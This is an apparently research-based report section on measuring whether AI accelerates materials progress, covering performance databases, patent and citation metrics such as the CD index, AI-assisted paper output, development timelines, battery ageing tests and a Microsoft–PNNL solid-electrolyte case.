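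SuperCon, from Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, lists about 33,000 superconductors and related materials. Most entries give little more than a chemical composition and a transition temperature. An analyst can use these to plot the record transition temperature over time, provided they exclude measurements under high pressure. But the record at ordinary pressure has risen too rarely to reveal a modest speedup. The median or 90th percentile would change more often, but it would mainly reflect which families of superconductors were popular with researchers.

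The Perovskite Database describes more than 42,000 solar cells from papers published up to early 2020. Jesper Jacobsson and colleagues compiled it with the help of many volunteers, recording up to 100 details for each cell. Because it includes ordinary cells as well as record-setting ones, an analyst can calculate percentiles and count the results published each year. The data end before AI language models became common in laboratories, so they would make a good baseline if someone extended the database by the same method.

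For newer cells, *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* (2026) collects the best results from peer-reviewed papers each year. It includes measures of stability and flexibility that the NLR chart lacks. A company can set a certified record without publishing a paper, so the two sources will sometimes list different cells as the best.

### Software that extracts data from papers

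Compiling such databases by hand takes years, so researchers increasingly use software. In 2020 Shu Huang and Jacqueline Cole of the University of Cambridge published a database of battery materials that their software had extracted from 229,061 papers. It has 292,313 records of five properties, including capacity and voltage. About 80% of the records were correct when checked against the papers, which suggests that nearly 60,000 are wrong.

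Newer software makes fewer mistakes and collects more detail. *AI agent mines 3,000+ papers to create comprehensive lithium metal battery database* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes LLMB, an AI agent from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology that combines language models with a tool that reads graphs. LLMB collected data on 8,074 battery cells from 3,606 papers. It identified the names of cells with an F1 score of 96.4%, a measure that combines the share of extracted names that are correct with the share of real names that the software finds. It scored 99.3% at merging data about the same cell. LLMB also records operating conditions, which an analyst needs to apply a test protocol.

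Even very good software can ruin a frontier series, because errors that greatly overstate performance can become false records. If software errors doubled the recorded capacity of one in every 1,000 cells in LLMB, about eight of its 8,074 cells would have false values. Most of the eight would probably rank above the true record, though they would hardly change the average.

This problem is easy to fix because only the highest results affect the record. A person could check just the top 50 cells for each year against the original papers. Cells that the software missed are harder to find, but they distort the record less. If the software misses 5% of cells, it has a 5% chance of missing any particular record, and the next-best cell is usually only slightly worse.

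A correctly extracted number may also be an assumption rather than a measurement. *Automated Extraction of Techno-Economic Data from 76,000 Energy System Studies* (2026) found systematic differences between the costs that energy studies assume and the costs that companies pay. Academic values tend to lag behind market data, partly because papers take time to publish. An analyst who treated these assumptions as observations would therefore tend to date advances too late.

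### What published data leave out

Researchers seldom publish their failures. In 2016 NREL was measuring about 4,000 solar-cell samples a year, but only about one a month was submitted as a possible record. The chart shows only the successful claims, and nobody knows how many cells failed before their makers sent anything to NREL.

This omission could hide one of AI's main benefits. Suppose chemists used to make ten cells for every one that worked, and AI reduced that to two. They would save a lot of time and material, but if they published the same number of working cells as before, none of these databases would show the savings.

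Companies also keep results secret. Solar manufacturers have a reason to publicize records because efficiency helps sell panels, but a battery maker may not want competitors to know what its next cell can do. If companies used AI to find better materials and kept them secret, the published record would stay flat until the products went on sale. If they instead began to publish results they had held back for years, the record would jump without any recent progress.

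### Which series analysts could use now

| Dataset | Confirmed by test laboratories | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| NLR solar-cell chart | every record | ready, with a separate baseline for each cell type |
| SuperCon | no | ready after checks of the highest entries, but the record rarely moves |
| Starrydata | no | usable after removal of inconsistent samples |
| Perovskite Database | some cells | good baseline to early 2020, needs newer data |
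| Performance Curve Database | no | chemical costs need more than 50 years of new data |
| Battery data from papers | no | starting material for a new series |

The first series to build should be for batteries, because the field is large and much of the older evidence still exists. Manufacturers' data sheets give the weight and capacity of cells going back to the 1990s, and analysts can check a current data sheet by buying the cell, weighing it and discharging it. They can't do this reliably for old cells, which lose capacity on the shelf, so the early part of the series would remain uncertain.

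Laboratory battery cells would need a system closer to the one used for solar cells. A few independent laboratories would have to agree on a protocol, test cells that researchers send them, and publish how many they tested and which ones set records. Catalysts would need the same arrangement for each important reaction, since a record for making ammonia has no bearing on one for splitting water. Unlike the data sheets, these tests could not supply a baseline for earlier years.

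## Papers, patents and citations

Batteries and catalysts have no certified performance records, but public databases hold decades of papers and patents from every field. The number of papers or patents is a poor guide to how fast a technology improves. Measures that use citations or text are better at distinguishing fast technologies from slow ones, but most take three to ten years to compute, and some could not detect a speedup that affected every field at once.

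### Why raw counts mislead

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years, in exchange for publishing how it works. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so a count of applications filed in 2026 will not be complete until mid-2028. Counts of granted patents take longer, because examiners often need two years or more.

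The number of patents also depends on law and business strategy. Companies keep some inventions secret, and US universities could not collect royalties on patents before 1980, as Benson and Magee point out. In China, many local governments paid people to apply for patents, which encouraged applications of little value. In 2021 the national patent office told them to stop paying for applications and to phase out the remaining subsidies by 2025. The number of Chinese applications could therefore rise when these payments start and fall when they end, even if the rate of invention stays the same.

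Patent counts predict technological progress poorly, even within the US system. Benson and Magee compared the improvement rates of 28 technologies with the number of US patents in each from 1976 to 2013. The correlation was 0.33, which could be due to chance (p = 0.085). Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee found in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that the number of patents explained about 2% of the variation in estimated rates across 1,757 technologies.

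These tests compare different technologies, so a sudden rise in battery patents could still mean faster progress in batteries. But Singh and his co-authors cite earlier work by Magee that found performance kept growing exponentially even where the number of patents did not.

### What AI has done to paper counts

AI has made papers much easier to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints were posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences).

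To recognize AI-written text, the researchers compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract sufficiently resembled the rewrites. AI users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted AI. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, 43–89%, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained 24–46%. This suggests much of the gain came from easier writing in English.

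The figures may overstate AI's effect. The study counts authors as AI users only once they post a paper, so the recorded start of AI use may simply coincide with a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown causation. On the other hand, their method misses authors who heavily edit AI text, and their data end before today's much stronger models.

If half the scientists in a field adopt AI and each then writes 36% more papers, the field's paper output rises by 18%, even if nobody runs an extra experiment. That is about as much as it would rise in four years of growth at 4% a year.

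Analysts cannot filter out weak papers by looking for clumsy writing. In papers written without AI, more complex language went with a higher chance of later appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but in AI-assisted papers it went with a lower chance. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines AI as a research method rather than a writing aid. The study, which Nature published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six sciences, including chemistry and materials science. A language model trained for the purpose identified 310,957 of these papers (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The definition of AI is broad and includes older statistical methods such as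 principal component analysis. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not.

A threefold gap in output could arise even if AI had no effect. Suppose nine in ten scientists publish one paper a year, the tenth publishes ten, and every paper has the same 0.75% chance of using AI. Scientists with an AI paper would then average 5.7 papers a year and the others 1.8, because the prolific scientists are nearly ten times as likely to have an AI paper. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which should remove some of this bias, but they also say they cannot fully establish cause.

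Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics. A second model represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The "knowledge extent" of a batch of papers is roughly the diameter of the region they cover. It was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to AI's reliance on plentiful data.

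The difference in range is small, and a narrower focus does not necessarily mean slower progress. If AI drew chemists away from obscure compounds and toward batteries, batteries might improve faster. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also looked for shrinking topic diversity, in about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, and reached the overall conclusion stated in its title. The five disciplines it covered did not include chemistry or materials science.

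### Estimating improvement rates from patent citations

Patents cite earlier patents, and these citations contain more information about progress than the number of patents does. For each of their 28 technologies, Benson and Magee first selected the patents that belonged to both a relevant US patent class and a relevant international one. They then tested ten measures on each set. The best was the average number of citations that a patent received within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate. Their fitted line is

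k = 0.16 × c − 0.23

where c is that average and k is the yearly improvement rate. If later patents cite a technology's patents twice each within three years, the line predicts improvement of 9% a year. With three citations each, it predicts 25%. The correlation stayed strong when Benson and Magee repeatedly split the technologies into random halves. They do not think that citations cause progress, but that important inventions which others quickly build on lead to both.

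Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, measured each patent's centrality in the whole citation network, which is how often it lies on a path of citations between two other patents. A patent links no pairs until a later patent cites it. If it cites two earlier patents and three later ones cite it, it links six pairs.

Older patents and those in crowded fields would score higher on this count for reasons unrelated to progress. The researchers therefore compared each patent's count with its count in 1,000 randomly rearranged networks that kept the number of citations each patent made and received. They then ranked each patent's result against those of patents filed in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

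The final step is an equation fitted to 30 technologies with measured improvement rates:

k = e^(6.16 × X − 5.02) × e^(σ²/2)

where X is the average centrality of the patents that a technology's patents cite. The last factor corrects a bias that comes from fitting logarithms, and equals about 1.21. For batteries X is 0.441, which gives 12.1% a year.

Centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the improvement rates. That is impressive for a method that uses no performance data on the technology in question, but individual estimates can be far off. Triulzi and Magee list the measured and estimated rates, including these for technologies that depend heavily on materials:

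| Technology | Measured rate | Estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| Permanent magnets | 4.8% | 17.9% |
| Superconductors | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| Fuel cells | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Solar cells | 9.5% | 16.1% |
| Capacitors | 14.6% | 8.8% |

The estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies, but it is 3.7 times too high for magnets. Errors may be larger for other technologies, because the researchers fitted the equation to these 30. However, they chose centrality because it predicted best when they fitted the equation to half of the technologies and tested it on the rest.

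Singh, Triulzi and Magee extended the method to almost everything with a US patent. Using 5.1 million patents from 1976 to 2015, they examined every possible pairing of a US patent class with an international one. They treated a pairing as a technology if it contained at least 100 patents and more than would be expected by chance. This gave 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of the patents. Estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software. The average is 19%, but more than 60% of technologies have rates below 12.5%. The estimate for non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells, a single category, is 13.3%.

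This method is useful for identifying which technologies improve quickly, but it would be poor at detecting a speedup, because its equation describes differences between technologies and it treats each technology's rate of progress as constant for decades. Nobody has shown that a technology's centrality rises when its progress accelerates.

Centrality ranks each patent against others from the same year, so the average over all patents is always about 0.5. If AI tripled the pace of every technology at once, the average estimate would stay the same. A tripling in batteries alone could show up, but only if battery patents became almost as central as those for 3D printing.

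A single company would find it hard to raise the estimate for a whole technology. If it added 300 patents with the highest possible centrality to the roughly 31,000 for batteries and fuel cells, the estimated rate would rise only from 13.3% to about 13.8%. The company could more easily raise the score of its own patents, for example by citing more central patents in the version that uses cited patents.

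### Finding breakthroughs in the words of patents

Inventors do not always cite the work they build on, and US patents did not routinely list citations until 1947. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy avoided both problems in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021) by comparing the words of US patents filed since 1840. They reasoned that a breakthrough differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, because other inventors adopt its ideas.

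The method first gives each word a weight, which is high if a patent uses the word often and few earlier patents used it at all. "Transistor" would therefore count heavily in a patent from 1950 and much less in one from 1990. The similarity of two patents is the overlap between their weighted words, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. The importance of a patent is then

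importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

If a patent for a new electrolyte has a total similarity of 20 to the patents of the previous five years and 60 to those of the next ten, its importance is 60 divided by 20, or 3. A patent that resembles both groups equally scores 1. After adjusting for differences between years, Kelly and his co-authors call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs.

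The adjustment subtracts each year's average because language and the number of patents change over time. This would also remove an equal rise in the importance of every patent, so the measure could miss a general speedup too. It might still detect a speedup in a single field, but the standard version needs ten years of later patents. A version with a shorter window would be available sooner but would use less evidence.

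A company could raise its score by inventing new terms for familiar ideas, then repeating them in follow-up patents. AI makes such patents cheaper to draft, though the company would still have to pay the filing fees. AI could also distort the measure unintentionally. If patent lawyers start using the same few language models, patents may share more words, and those filed just before the change could look less influential than they were.

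### How the CD index works

The consolidation–disruption (CD) index measures whether a paper or patent replaces earlier work or builds on it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017. Suppose that paper P describes a new solid electrolyte and cites two earlier papers, X and Y. In the next five years, six papers cite at least one of the three:

| Later papers | What they cite | Group |
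|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | P only | F |
| 4 and 5 | P and X | B |
| 6 | Y only | R |

The index is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where each letter stands for the number of papers in that group. Here it is (3 − 2) / (3 + 2 + 1), or 0.17. A score of 1 means that everyone who cites P ignores the work it cited, as if P had made that work obsolete. A score of −1 means that everyone who cites P also cites its predecessors.

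Small changes to a reference list can greatly alter the score. If P had not cited X, papers 4 and 5 would have moved to group F, and the score would have been 5 / 6, or 0.83, for the same research. P's authors could also raise the original score from 0.17 to 0.38 by writing two more papers that cite P but not X or Y.

Yang (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?*, proves that it is computationally hard in general to find the best way to raise several papers' scores at once by merging, adding or deleting papers. This offers little protection against manipulation in practice, because Yang also shows that a fast method exists for raising a single paper's score by adding others.

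AI may also already be changing scores by changing what researchers cite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cite work that is on average 0.38 years younger and slightly less cited. If fewer papers cite P's references, group R shrinks and the score moves away from zero, whether or not the research has changed.

### The dispute over declining disruption

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in Nature that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They calculated the index, with a five-year window, for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In the physical sciences, the average fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. The finding came up in congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials, according to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

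Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the measured decline to missing references. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show which later papers cite those references, so groups B and R are empty. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Old records lack references more often than new ones, so the average score would fall as records became more complete, even if science stayed the same.

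A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the original charts. When Holst and colleagues left such papers out, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also inspected 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references; 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have some. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper made and received, the decline was nearly the same.

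Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains after the critics' own corrections. Adjusted for papers without references, the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compared this drop with the difference between the score of an average paper (0.040) and that of a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also argued that shuffling leaves group R unchanged, and that this alone would reproduce much of the trend. Without R in the index, scores decline in the real networks but not in the shuffled ones.

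They also argue that the critics used worse data. About 20% of the critics' sample, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, was not research. The original study used the Web of Science database, which contained 48 of the 100 papers that the critics inspected and had correctly recorded references for 45 of those 48.

Nature published the critique and a reply on August 12, 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their claim. In the title given by their university, VUB (2026), they claim only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline.

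Both sides are partly right. A decline of 0.082 remains after the correction, which is less than a quarter of the fall first reported for the physical sciences, though the corrected figure covers all fields and adjusts for other changes in citation habits. Papers with a perfect score make up 4.3% of the papers in Web of Science, which is enough to account for the whole average of 0.040 if both figures describe the same papers. A small change in record-keeping could therefore move the average enough to be mistaken for a large change in science.

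*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, so it is not an independent review. Some of the studies do not use citation data, including one that compared the features of 4,114 car models.

The recent trend matters more for a baseline than the fall since 1945, but it is less clear. One study on the list found that changes between 1995 and 2015 were "at the level of noise" after corrections. Another found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If AI added many ordinary papers, the average score would fall even if scientists made as many breakthroughs as before, so it would be safer to track the number of highly disruptive papers.

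Disruption is also different from progress. Battery records rose steadily during the decades when the CD index fell. If AI helped engineers improve lithium-ion cells three times as fast by refining known materials, their papers would tend to cite earlier work and score low on the index.

*Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) shows that the usual practice of calculating the index from US patent citations alone systematically distorts comparisons between countries.

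### How long each measure takes

Suppose a chemist publishes a paper on a new cathode in January 2027 and files for a US patent the same month, which the patent office grants two years later. Analysts could include the invention in each measure by roughly these dates:

| Measure | What analysts have to wait for | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | the paper to appear in a database | 2027 |
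| Number of patent applications | publication after 18 months | mid-2028 |
| Centrality of the patents it cites | grant | 2029 |
| Early citations, or its own centrality | three years after grant | 2032 |
| CD index of the paper | five years of citations | 2032 |
| CD index of the patent | five years after grant | 2034 |
| Text-based importance | ten years of later patents | 2037 |

The measures available soonest are also the easiest to inflate. Shorter citation windows would reduce the delay. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026), for example, calculates the CD index after only 18 months, but few papers have many citations by then. Mariani, Medo and Lafond found in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (2018) that patents gather citations much more slowly than papers. Their measure, which adjusts centrality for a patent's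 age, identifies significant patents earlier than citation counts do.

Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, tried to avoid the wait for citations by using abstracts instead. Their test case was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017 and soon replaced an older design called the recurrent network. A cheap language model read 23,567 abstracts and recorded whether each paper relied on recurrent networks. The method was set to raise an alarm if the share of such papers rose well above its earlier level for two quarters in a row. The alarm came in early 2016, while the five-year CD index could not have been calculated for the Transformer paper until 2022.

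The six-year lead overstates how much warning the signal gave. The signal came when reliance on recurrent networks peaked at 61%, more than a year before the Transformer existed. It had detected the rise of recurrent networks, which looks like a warning of their fall only in hindsight. In a second test, on computer vision, the signal came at about the same time as the breakthrough.

The same work contains stronger evidence against the CD index. Three versions of it stayed close to zero throughout the shift to Transformers, even when calculated with all the citations accumulated since. BERT, one of the most influential early Transformer models, scored −0.06. If the index barely moved during one of the largest changes in recent computer science, it could easily miss a change of similar size in batteries.

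Reading abstracts could work in materials science. Analysts could, for instance, track how many battery papers assume a liquid electrolyte. They would have to choose the assumption in advance, and the count would show when researchers changed direction, not how fast their batteries improved.

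## Time from a new material to a product

Analysts can measure how long a new material takes to become a product by counting the years from the first laboratory result to the first sale. Papers and patents show how ideas spread, but they don't measure this delay. The usual estimate for new materials is 10 to 20 years. The United States and China both set out to halve it, and neither has generally succeeded. AI has mainly sped up the earliest stages of development, but the later stages take most of the time.

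### How long the stages take

Development has roughly six stages. Researchers design a material, synthesize a sample and test it. Engineers then scale up production from grams to tons. Customers qualify the material, which means checking that it meets their requirements for safety, lifetime and consistency. Finally, a manufacturer builds or converts a factory.

The measured time from a new material to a product depends heavily on the chosen start and end points. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) dates the lithium-ion battery's invention to 1979, its first sale to 1991 and its widespread use to 2006, which gives 12 years to the first sale and 27 in total. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) counts 20 years, from a laboratory concept in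 the mid-1970s to wide adoption in the late 1990s. Microsoft's *Discoveries in weeks, not years* counts nearly a century from the first interest in lithium for batteries, in the early 1900s, to a rechargeable product. An analyst who timed old materials from the first idea and new ones from the first prototype would find a speedup even if development had not become faster.

Lithium iron phosphate, now a common battery cathode, shows that finding a compound may take up little of the time needed to develop a product. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas proposed it as a cathode in 1997. The compound occurs in nature as a mineral, so nobody had to discover it, but it conducts electricity poorly. Researchers addressed this by making the particles smaller and coating them with carbon. By 2006, DeWalt was selling power tools that ran on lithium iron phosphate cells. It took until about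 2024 for the material to reach nearly half of the electric-car battery market.

Solid electrolytes have taken longer to reach customers. The US company QuantumScape, founded in 2010, sent its first prototype cells to carmakers in December 2022. It began shipping B samples, the next formal stage, in October 2024, so after 14 years its cells were still in qualification. Building a factory adds more time, even when the chemistry is familiar. Tesla broke ground on its Nevada battery plant in 2014, and the plant began making cells in January 2017.

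Making a sample is quick by comparison. Shannon Lee, a chemist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), told Microsoft that one new electrolyte takes ten hours or more to make, and that other materials can take a week or two. Synthesis becomes a long stage when a team has to repeat it many times.

### Two attempts to halve the wait

The Materials Genome Initiative, which the Obama administration launched in June 2011, aimed to cut development time by more than 50%. Its founding document puts the time from initial research to first use at "about 10 to 20 years". The initiative planned to share data between the teams that handle different stages and to replace some experiments with simulations. The National Science and Technology Council, which wrote the document, also quoted a 2008 forecast by the National Research Council that computer tools could cut the cycle to two or three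 years.

A range of 10 to 20 years is a poor baseline because the average could fall from 20 years to 10, meeting the initiative's goal, and still be within the range. To test whether the time had halved, analysts would need start and finish dates for materials chosen by the same rules before and after 2011.

China later began a parallel program, Materials Genome Engineering, to halve both development time and cost. In December 2026 Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, said that neither goal had been generally achieved anywhere in the world, according to Guangming Daily's *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗？* (2026). This is an expert's judgment, not a measurement. In *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, the US officials Friedersdorf and Warren (2025) similarly describe the move from laboratory to factory as "typically too slow", even though both worked on the American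 initiative and had reason to stress its successes.

Friedersdorf and Warren report successes, mostly in metals. Engineers developed new alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for coins in a fraction of the usual time. Alloy designers can use a modeling method called CALPHAD, which researchers have improved for 50 years and industry uses widely. The approach also works well when the new material is close in composition to a known one. It works less well for polymers, which lack mature models. Even for alloys, the databases cover only some of the possible compositions. Friedersdorf and Warren call the experiments needed to fill these gaps the critical bottleneck.

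A professor at Northwestern University told Guangming Daily that developing an alloy might once have taken 20 years and may now take between six months and three years, which would be about 7 to 40 times faster. This could be true of some alloys but not of batteries, so an average speedup over all materials would depend partly on the share that were alloys.

### The limit that slow stages impose

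If AI speeds up only some stages, the others limit the gain. The overall speedup is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes. This relation is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If AI makes 30% of the work ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37 times, faster. If that 30% took no time at all, the speedup would still be only 1 / 0.7, or 1.43.

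*How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026) reports that researchers in Berkeley aim to discover materials 10 to 100 times faster than is normal today. If discovery takes 30% of the total time to develop a product and the other steps took as long as before, the overall speedup would be between 1.37 and 1.42 times. Halving the total time would require a tenfold speedup in steps that make up 56% of it, and cutting it to a third would require the same speedup in steps that make up 74%.

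An invented 15-year project shows which stages matter. The figures are in years:

| Stage | Without AI | Design and synthesis 10 times faster | Testing also 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Synthesis | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Testing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Scale-up | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Qualification | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Factory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 10.95 | 7.95 |
| Speedup | – | 1.37 | 1.89 |

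Even if design, synthesis and testing became instant, the last three stages (scale-up, qualification and construction) would still take 6.5 years, so the whole process could speed up by a factor of at most 2.3. A larger speedup would require shortening at least one of those three stages.

When a material fails a test, the team often has to start over, but the formula assumes that every project goes through the same steps in the same order. Suppose each attempt at synthesis and testing takes four years, one in three succeeds, and a team makes one attempt at a time. The team would need 12 years on average. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to eight years, even though no step had become faster. Better choices about what to try could therefore save time in stages that AI cannot speed up directly.

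To become products, new materials would have to be better on every property at once. The American Physical Society describes a molecule that researchers found with machine learning for use in flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. It lasted 1,000 times longer than earlier organic candidates but did not dissolve well enough to use, so the team had to keep searching.

Shorter development times raise the number of new materials reaching the market each year only temporarily, unless companies also start more projects. Suppose companies start developing one material a year and each takes 15 years. If development time fell to ten years, five extra materials would arrive during the transition, and then the rate would return to one a year. If AI instead doubled the number of projects started, twice as many materials would eventually reach the market each year, though each would still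 take 15 years. Analysts should therefore measure both how long projects take and how many finish.

### Whether AI can shorten battery ageing tests

Of the slow stages, testing is the one where automation could most clearly produce a large gain. *PNNL and Ampcera to Commercialize All-Solid-State Battery Materials* (Risenmay and Brettman, 2025) describes a solid-state material whose prototype remained stable for 6,000 charge-discharge cycles. At one cycle every two hours, a test of that length takes 500 days. A robot could assemble the cells faster and test more of them in parallel, but it couldn't shorten the time each cell takes to complete its cycles.

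Engineers already speed up ageing by heating cells. If the reactions that age a cell run twice as fast for every 10 °C rise, a cell at 45 °C ages four times as fast as one at 25 °C. But heat may also start reactions that would never matter in normal use, and then the test gives the wrong lifetime.

Another way to shorten battery testing is to predict a cell's lifetime from its first few weeks of data. In 2019 Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues published a study of 124 commercial lithium iron phosphate cells, which lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. They compared how much charge each cell delivered at each voltage in its tenth and hundredth cycles. Small differences between the two curves revealed damage before the cell had lost much capacity. Their best model used data from the first 100 cycles to predict lifetimes with an average error of about 9%. Stopping after 100 cycles would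 shorten the test by 90% for a cell that lasts 1,000 cycles.

Attia and colleagues then used early prediction to choose among 224 ways of charging a cell in ten minutes. Software picked which to test next, and within 16 days the team had found charging methods that gave cells a long life. They estimated that testing every method to the end would have taken more than 500 days. That is a speedup of more than 30 times, but only relative to exhaustive testing, which is a slow baseline here as it is for the acceleration factor.

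Predicting a battery's life from its first 100 cycles requires examples of the kind of failure being predicted. Severson and colleagues trained and tested their model on one type of cell, and had to run many of those cells to failure. A new solid electrolyte might crack or lose contact with the electrodes, and data from cells with liquid electrolytes would contain no examples of these failures. Researchers would first have to run a set of the new cells to failure, so early prediction helps more with later variants of a material than with the first. Batteries also deteriorate while unused, and 100 quick cycles are a poor guide to how a battery will age over a decade in a parked car.

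Simulation could in principle avoid this problem. The National Science and Technology Council noted in 2011 that researchers could measure how atoms vibrate but could not predict from this how a material would wear over years. Vijay Murugesan, who leads a materials group at PNNL, told Microsoft that he still dreamed of software that could predict how a battery would perform after 10,000 cycles and five years of use. TechSpot's *Scientists at Microsoft, IBM, and others are turning to AI* reports that IBM uses digital twins, computer models of particular batteries, to predict performance over thousands of cycles in a fraction of the test time. Carmakers would have to trust such predictions before shortening qualification, but it would take a decade to fully check a ten-year forecast.

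Other plans do not try to speed up the later stages. Berkeley Lab leads FORUM-AI, a four-year, $10 million project that aims to shorten the kind of decades-long research that the lithium-ion battery needed. Its AI agents would propose hypotheses, run simulations, direct synthesis in the A-Lab and analyze the results. The project's stated goals do not include scale-up, customer qualification or building factories.

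### Why recent projects look faster than they are

Suppose half of all new materials take five years to reach the market and half take 15, and that this never changes. In 2026 an analyst looks up every material that began development in 2016 or later and is already on sale. All of them took five years, because the slower ones are still in development. Materials that began development between 1996 and 2005 took ten years on average, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that development had become twice as fast.

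The unfinished projects are what statisticians call censored observations. Nobody knows how long they will take, but a project that began in 2018 and is still under way in 2026 has taken at least eight years. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, takes this into account:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to duration t

where S(t) is the estimated share of projects that take longer than t years. Each bracket stands for a duration at which at least one project finished, with d the number that finished and n the number still under way just before.

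The correction can matter even when only one project is unfinished. Gross and colleagues found a median of 32 years from invention to widespread use for 13 technologies, from mobile phones to nuclear power. They gave LED lights a duration of 24 years, from 1992 to 2016, but noted that LEDs were not yet in widespread use. In the Kaplan–Meier calculation, two technologies finish within 22 years, which leaves 11/13, or 85%, unfinished. LED lights then drop out of the count at 24 years. Two of the remaining ten technologies finish at 27 years, one at 29 and one at 32, which lowers the estimated unfinished share to 51%. That share falls below half only when the next technology finishes at 39 years, so the median becomes 39 years instead of 32. The change is this large partly because the sample is small.

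Gross and colleagues also left out technologies that failed, so their median describes only successes. The Kaplan–Meier method does not fully solve this problem, because an abandoned project will never finish. A safer measure is the share of all projects begun in a given year, including those later abandoned, that reach the market within, say, ten years. For projects begun in 2026, that share would be known in 2036.

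Measuring the time from a new material to a product requires a list of projects compiled when they start, because a list compiled from announcements would miss most failures. Funders could register each project and the date it passed each stage, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Analysts could then see within a few years whether synthesis or testing had become faster, long before the first products arrived.

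### How far AI-designed materials have got

One of the best-documented cases is a solid electrolyte from Microsoft and PNNL. In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (2024), Chen, Nguyen and colleagues started with 32.6 million candidate crystals. AI models predicted that about 590,000 would be stable. Further AI filters and slower physics calculations reduced these to 23, of which 18 had new compositions. The screening took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines. Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024) compares this with calculations and experiments that would take "multiple lifespans", which is another very slow baseline.

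The laboratory results were weaker. The team tried to make four yttrium chlorides, but three attempts produced the same lithium compound, which chemists already knew. The fourth material, Na₂LiYCl₆, formed as predicted. Its calculated conductivity was 0.12 millisiemens per centimeter at 27 °C, but the team measured only 0.0022 at 100 °C. The material conducts better when hot, and extrapolating the measurements down to 27 °C gives a conductivity several thousand times lower than predicted.

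The screen may also have rejected better materials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most known solid electrolytes would have failed their strict filter for electrochemical stability. They considered only perfectly ordered crystals, although many fast lithium conductors are disordered. They still regard the new compounds as viable candidates, partly because replacing a third of the sodium with lithium raised the conductivity about 37-fold.

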